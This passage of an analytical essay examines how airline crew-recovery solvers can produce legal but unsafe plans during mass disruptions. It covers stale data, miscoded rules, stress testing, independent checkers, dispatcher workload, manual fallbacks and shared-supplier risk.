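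There appears to be no public count of deferred repairs, expired deferrals or aircraft sent to airports that could not fix them in any of the four disruptions. There also seem to be no figures on how many flights each dispatcher handled or how many errors dispatchers caught. The closest evidence is crew scheduling's message to Southwest's dispatchers, which shows that staff could no longer get answers from another department for one safety check. On this evidence, an official decision reduced IndiGo's safety margin, and Southwest's probably shrank for some crews. For the other two disruptions, the public record shows only that airlines lost service.

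### How a legal plan can still be unsafe

A recovery solver can enforce every rule in its program and still produce an unsafe plan, if the information is old or the rules do not cover the danger. Age matters more as the number of changes grows. Suppose a plan covers 200 crews, and each has a 3 per cent chance that its position or remaining duty time will change during the 30 minutes needed to produce and approve the plan. The chance that the plan is still right for all of them is

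0.97²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%

and about six assignments will be wrong on average. If the whole process took one minute, with a 0.1 per cent chance of a change for each crew, the plan would be right for everyone 82 per cent of the time. A faster solver helps only if the information also arrives quickly. At Southwest, where crews waited hours to report their positions, a solver that ran in one second would still have been working with old data.

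Missing deferrals also become more dangerous in a mass disruption. The Faro swap involved one aircraft that a solver could have sent to an airport without a mechanic. In November 2026, 157 flights diverted to airports other than their origin or destination. If one in ten of those aircraft had an open deferral, which is only a guess, about 16 landed where nobody had planned to repair them. Their next flights might also have involved weather or routes that the deferral didn't allow.

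A programmer can also encode a rule wrongly. Airline systems often store times in UTC, which is five and a half hours behind Indian time. A program that checked for landings after midnight in UTC would miss a 1 a.m. landing in Delhi, which is 7:30 p.m. UTC the previous day. The solver would then allow a pilot too many night landings and mark every plan as legal.

Changing the rules during a disruption creates more chances for error. IndiGo's exemption covered only the A320 fleet and ended on 10 February. If somebody had also applied it to the airline's turboprops, or left it in the program on 11 February, the solver would have accepted illegal duties. Even if the exemption had been entered correctly, the solver would have treated duties that were more tiring as normal, because it has no information about why a limit existed.

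A recovery solver can assign duties that are legal but exhausting. If a pilot wakes at 7 a.m., reports at 3 p.m. and has a 12-hour limit, a delay could legally keep the pilot on duty until 3 a.m., after 20 hours awake. A solver also counts the hours between two duties as rest, but some Southwest crews had no hotel rooms and others spent hours on the telephone, so their records could show ten hours of rest when they had slept for five. A solver could limit estimated hours awake and start counting rest only after a hotel room is confirmed, but pilots would still have to be free to say that they were too tired.

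### Testing beyond the worst day on record

Airlines can test a solver by replaying past disruptions. For a realistic test, the solver should receive each message at the time it originally arrived, with its original errors. Corrected records from the end of the day would give the solver every crew's location, which nobody knew during the disruption. Testers also need a simulation, because once the solver's plan differs from the one the airline used, the historical record no longer shows what would have happened next.

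The bigger weakness of testing by replaying past disruptions is that the next one may be worse. Southwest's breakdown in October 2021 led to over 2,200 cancellations, and a similar one in December 2022 led to almost eight times as many. A solver that passed a replay of the 2021 breakdown could easily have failed in 2022.

A stress test should therefore increase the load until the solver falls behind. Testers could simulate closing a second hub, then a third, and record the age of the oldest unprocessed change. If that age stays below ten minutes at 300 changes an hour but climbs steadily at 400, the solver's limit lies between those rates. The airline can include that limit in the solver's operational design domain and start cancelling flights early when a forecast suggests that the load will exceed it. Early cancellations give planners time to keep crews near their next aircraft.

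Testers should also degrade the solver's inputs by delaying the crew feed for an hour, deleting some maintenance deferral records, sending messages twice or changing a duty rule halfway through the day. A solver passes if it rejects unsafe assignments or reports that it lacks the data to decide. It does not have to find a good plan, because on some days there may not be one.

### Checking the rules independently

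The value of a separate checking program depends mostly on whether it has its own information. Suppose a solver changes 2,000 assignments in a day and one in 1,000 breaks a rule, causing two violations. A checker that misses one violation in 100 would let through an average of 0.02 a day.

Now suppose a fifth of the violations come from wrong data that both programs use. The checker will miss all of these, so the average becomes

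2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.01 ≈ 0.42

or about 20 times as many. The checker's direct access to the technical log and crew records therefore matters more than the quality of its code.

Two teams can also misread the same rule in the same way. To guard against this, crew planners could work out test cases by hand, such as a landing one minute before midnight and one a minute after. Both programs would have to give the right answer before the airline used a new version. The airline should also recheck the plan shortly before each departure, because a plan that was legal at 4 p.m. may not be legal by 7 p.m.

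### Limiting changes and practising the fallback

Even a correct plan can overwhelm the people who have to carry it out. Suppose an airline has 15 dispatchers who can each recheck eight changed flights an hour, or 120 in total. If the solver issues 300 changes at 6 p.m., dispatchers will finish at 8:30 p.m., and any flight due to leave before dispatchers reach it will have to wait or leave with a hurried check. The airline could release changes only as fast as dispatchers can review them, starting with the earliest departures. It should exempt changes made for safety, such as replacing a tired crew, and count crew changes as well as flight changes toward the limit. Southwest's deep schedule cut reduced the number of flights but still left many crews in the wrong place.

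De Bruin and colleagues found that fewer changes made recovery more expensive. In a severe disruption, a strict cap on changes could also mean more cancellations. But these are mostly service problems, whereas a plan that nobody has time to check puts safety at risk.

Delta's automated system for calculating aircraft weight and balance failed on 22 November 2026, and staff had to do the calculations by hand. These calculations ensure that an aircraft is neither too heavy nor badly loaded. At Delta's request, the FAA held flights bound for Atlanta for about an hour. By that evening about 2,000 flights, or 58 per cent, had been delayed, according to AviationPros' *Delta System Outage Disrupts Flights Ahead of Thanksgiving Travel*. Delta blamed the fault for roughly 70 per cent of its delays and cancellations. The manual fallback worked as it should, because the airline slowed down but kept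 the safety check. An audit of that day's calculations could show how many errors staff made.

Crew recovery is harder to do by hand than weight calculations. Calculating one aircraft's weight doesn't affect any other flight, so extra staff can share the work. But moving a crew to one flight takes it away from another, and Southwest's schedulers could not keep track of thousands of these dependencies with pencil and paper. A better fallback would be a small schedule prepared in advance, in which each crew stays with one aircraft and returns to its base every day. The airline would cancel most other flights until its records were accurate again. Murray asked for full-scale exercises that include frontline staff, which would show whether people could switch to such a schedule in time.

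### When several airlines use one supplier

CrowdStrike's update disrupted several airlines on the same morning because they had all installed the same product. Recovery software could create a similar dependence, since three major US airlines already use GE's solver.

As with the three pressure sensors, failures with a shared cause matter most. Suppose each of three airlines loses its solver on one day in 1,000, and 5 per cent of those failures come from an update that all three receive. All three will then lose their solvers on the same day about once in 20,000 days, or once in 55 years. That is rare, but a supplier may be more likely to rush out an update during a busy period, when a failure would do the most harm.

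Airlines could also make the same bad decision while their solvers are working normally. If three airlines' solvers use the same forecast that a runway will reopen at 2 p.m., all three may delay their flights until then and arrive together. If the runway then stays closed, their crews will run out of duty time at about the same time, and the airlines will compete for the same hotel rooms.

A shared supplier also has advantages. It can fix a fault for all its customers once one airline finds it, and it can afford more testing than a small airline. Southwest's experience with SkySolver also shows that customers of one product do not always fail together. Airlines can keep most of these benefits by installing updates on different days, keeping the previous version ready to use, and getting the independent checker from another company. Each airline also needs its own copy of crew positions and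 open deferrals so it can run the reduced schedule if the supplier's service is down.

### Which view of automation holds up

Treating a recovery solver as only a commercial aid works on ordinary days but fails in a mass disruption. This approach relies on people to catch mistakes, and at Southwest the communication between those people broke down within days. Its supporters are right, though, that certifying SkySolver's search method would not have given Southwest its crews' locations, and that an airline can safely let suppliers improve that method without asking a regulator each time.

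Treating the solver as a system that shapes safety decisions has more support. Duty records, maintenance deferrals and coded rules determine which flights people consider, and a mistake in any of them can affect many flights at once. Regulators should therefore ask for evidence about the rules, the age of the data, the independent checker and the load at which the system can no longer keep up. The case rests more on how these systems work than on proven harm, since none of the public accounts identifies an unsafe departure caused by a solver.

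People cannot rebuild a large schedule by hand, as supporters of fuller automation argue and Southwest's schedulers found. But giving the solver more authority would not have located Southwest's crews or provided IndiGo with spare pilots. Airlines could start by automating the flow of information, letting crews report their location, remaining duty time and lack of a hotel room through a phone app. The solver would then have better data, and fewer pilots would spend their rest period on hold. Airlines whose systems had passed stress tests with late and missing data could later let the solver make swaps without approval, starting with the simplest ones.
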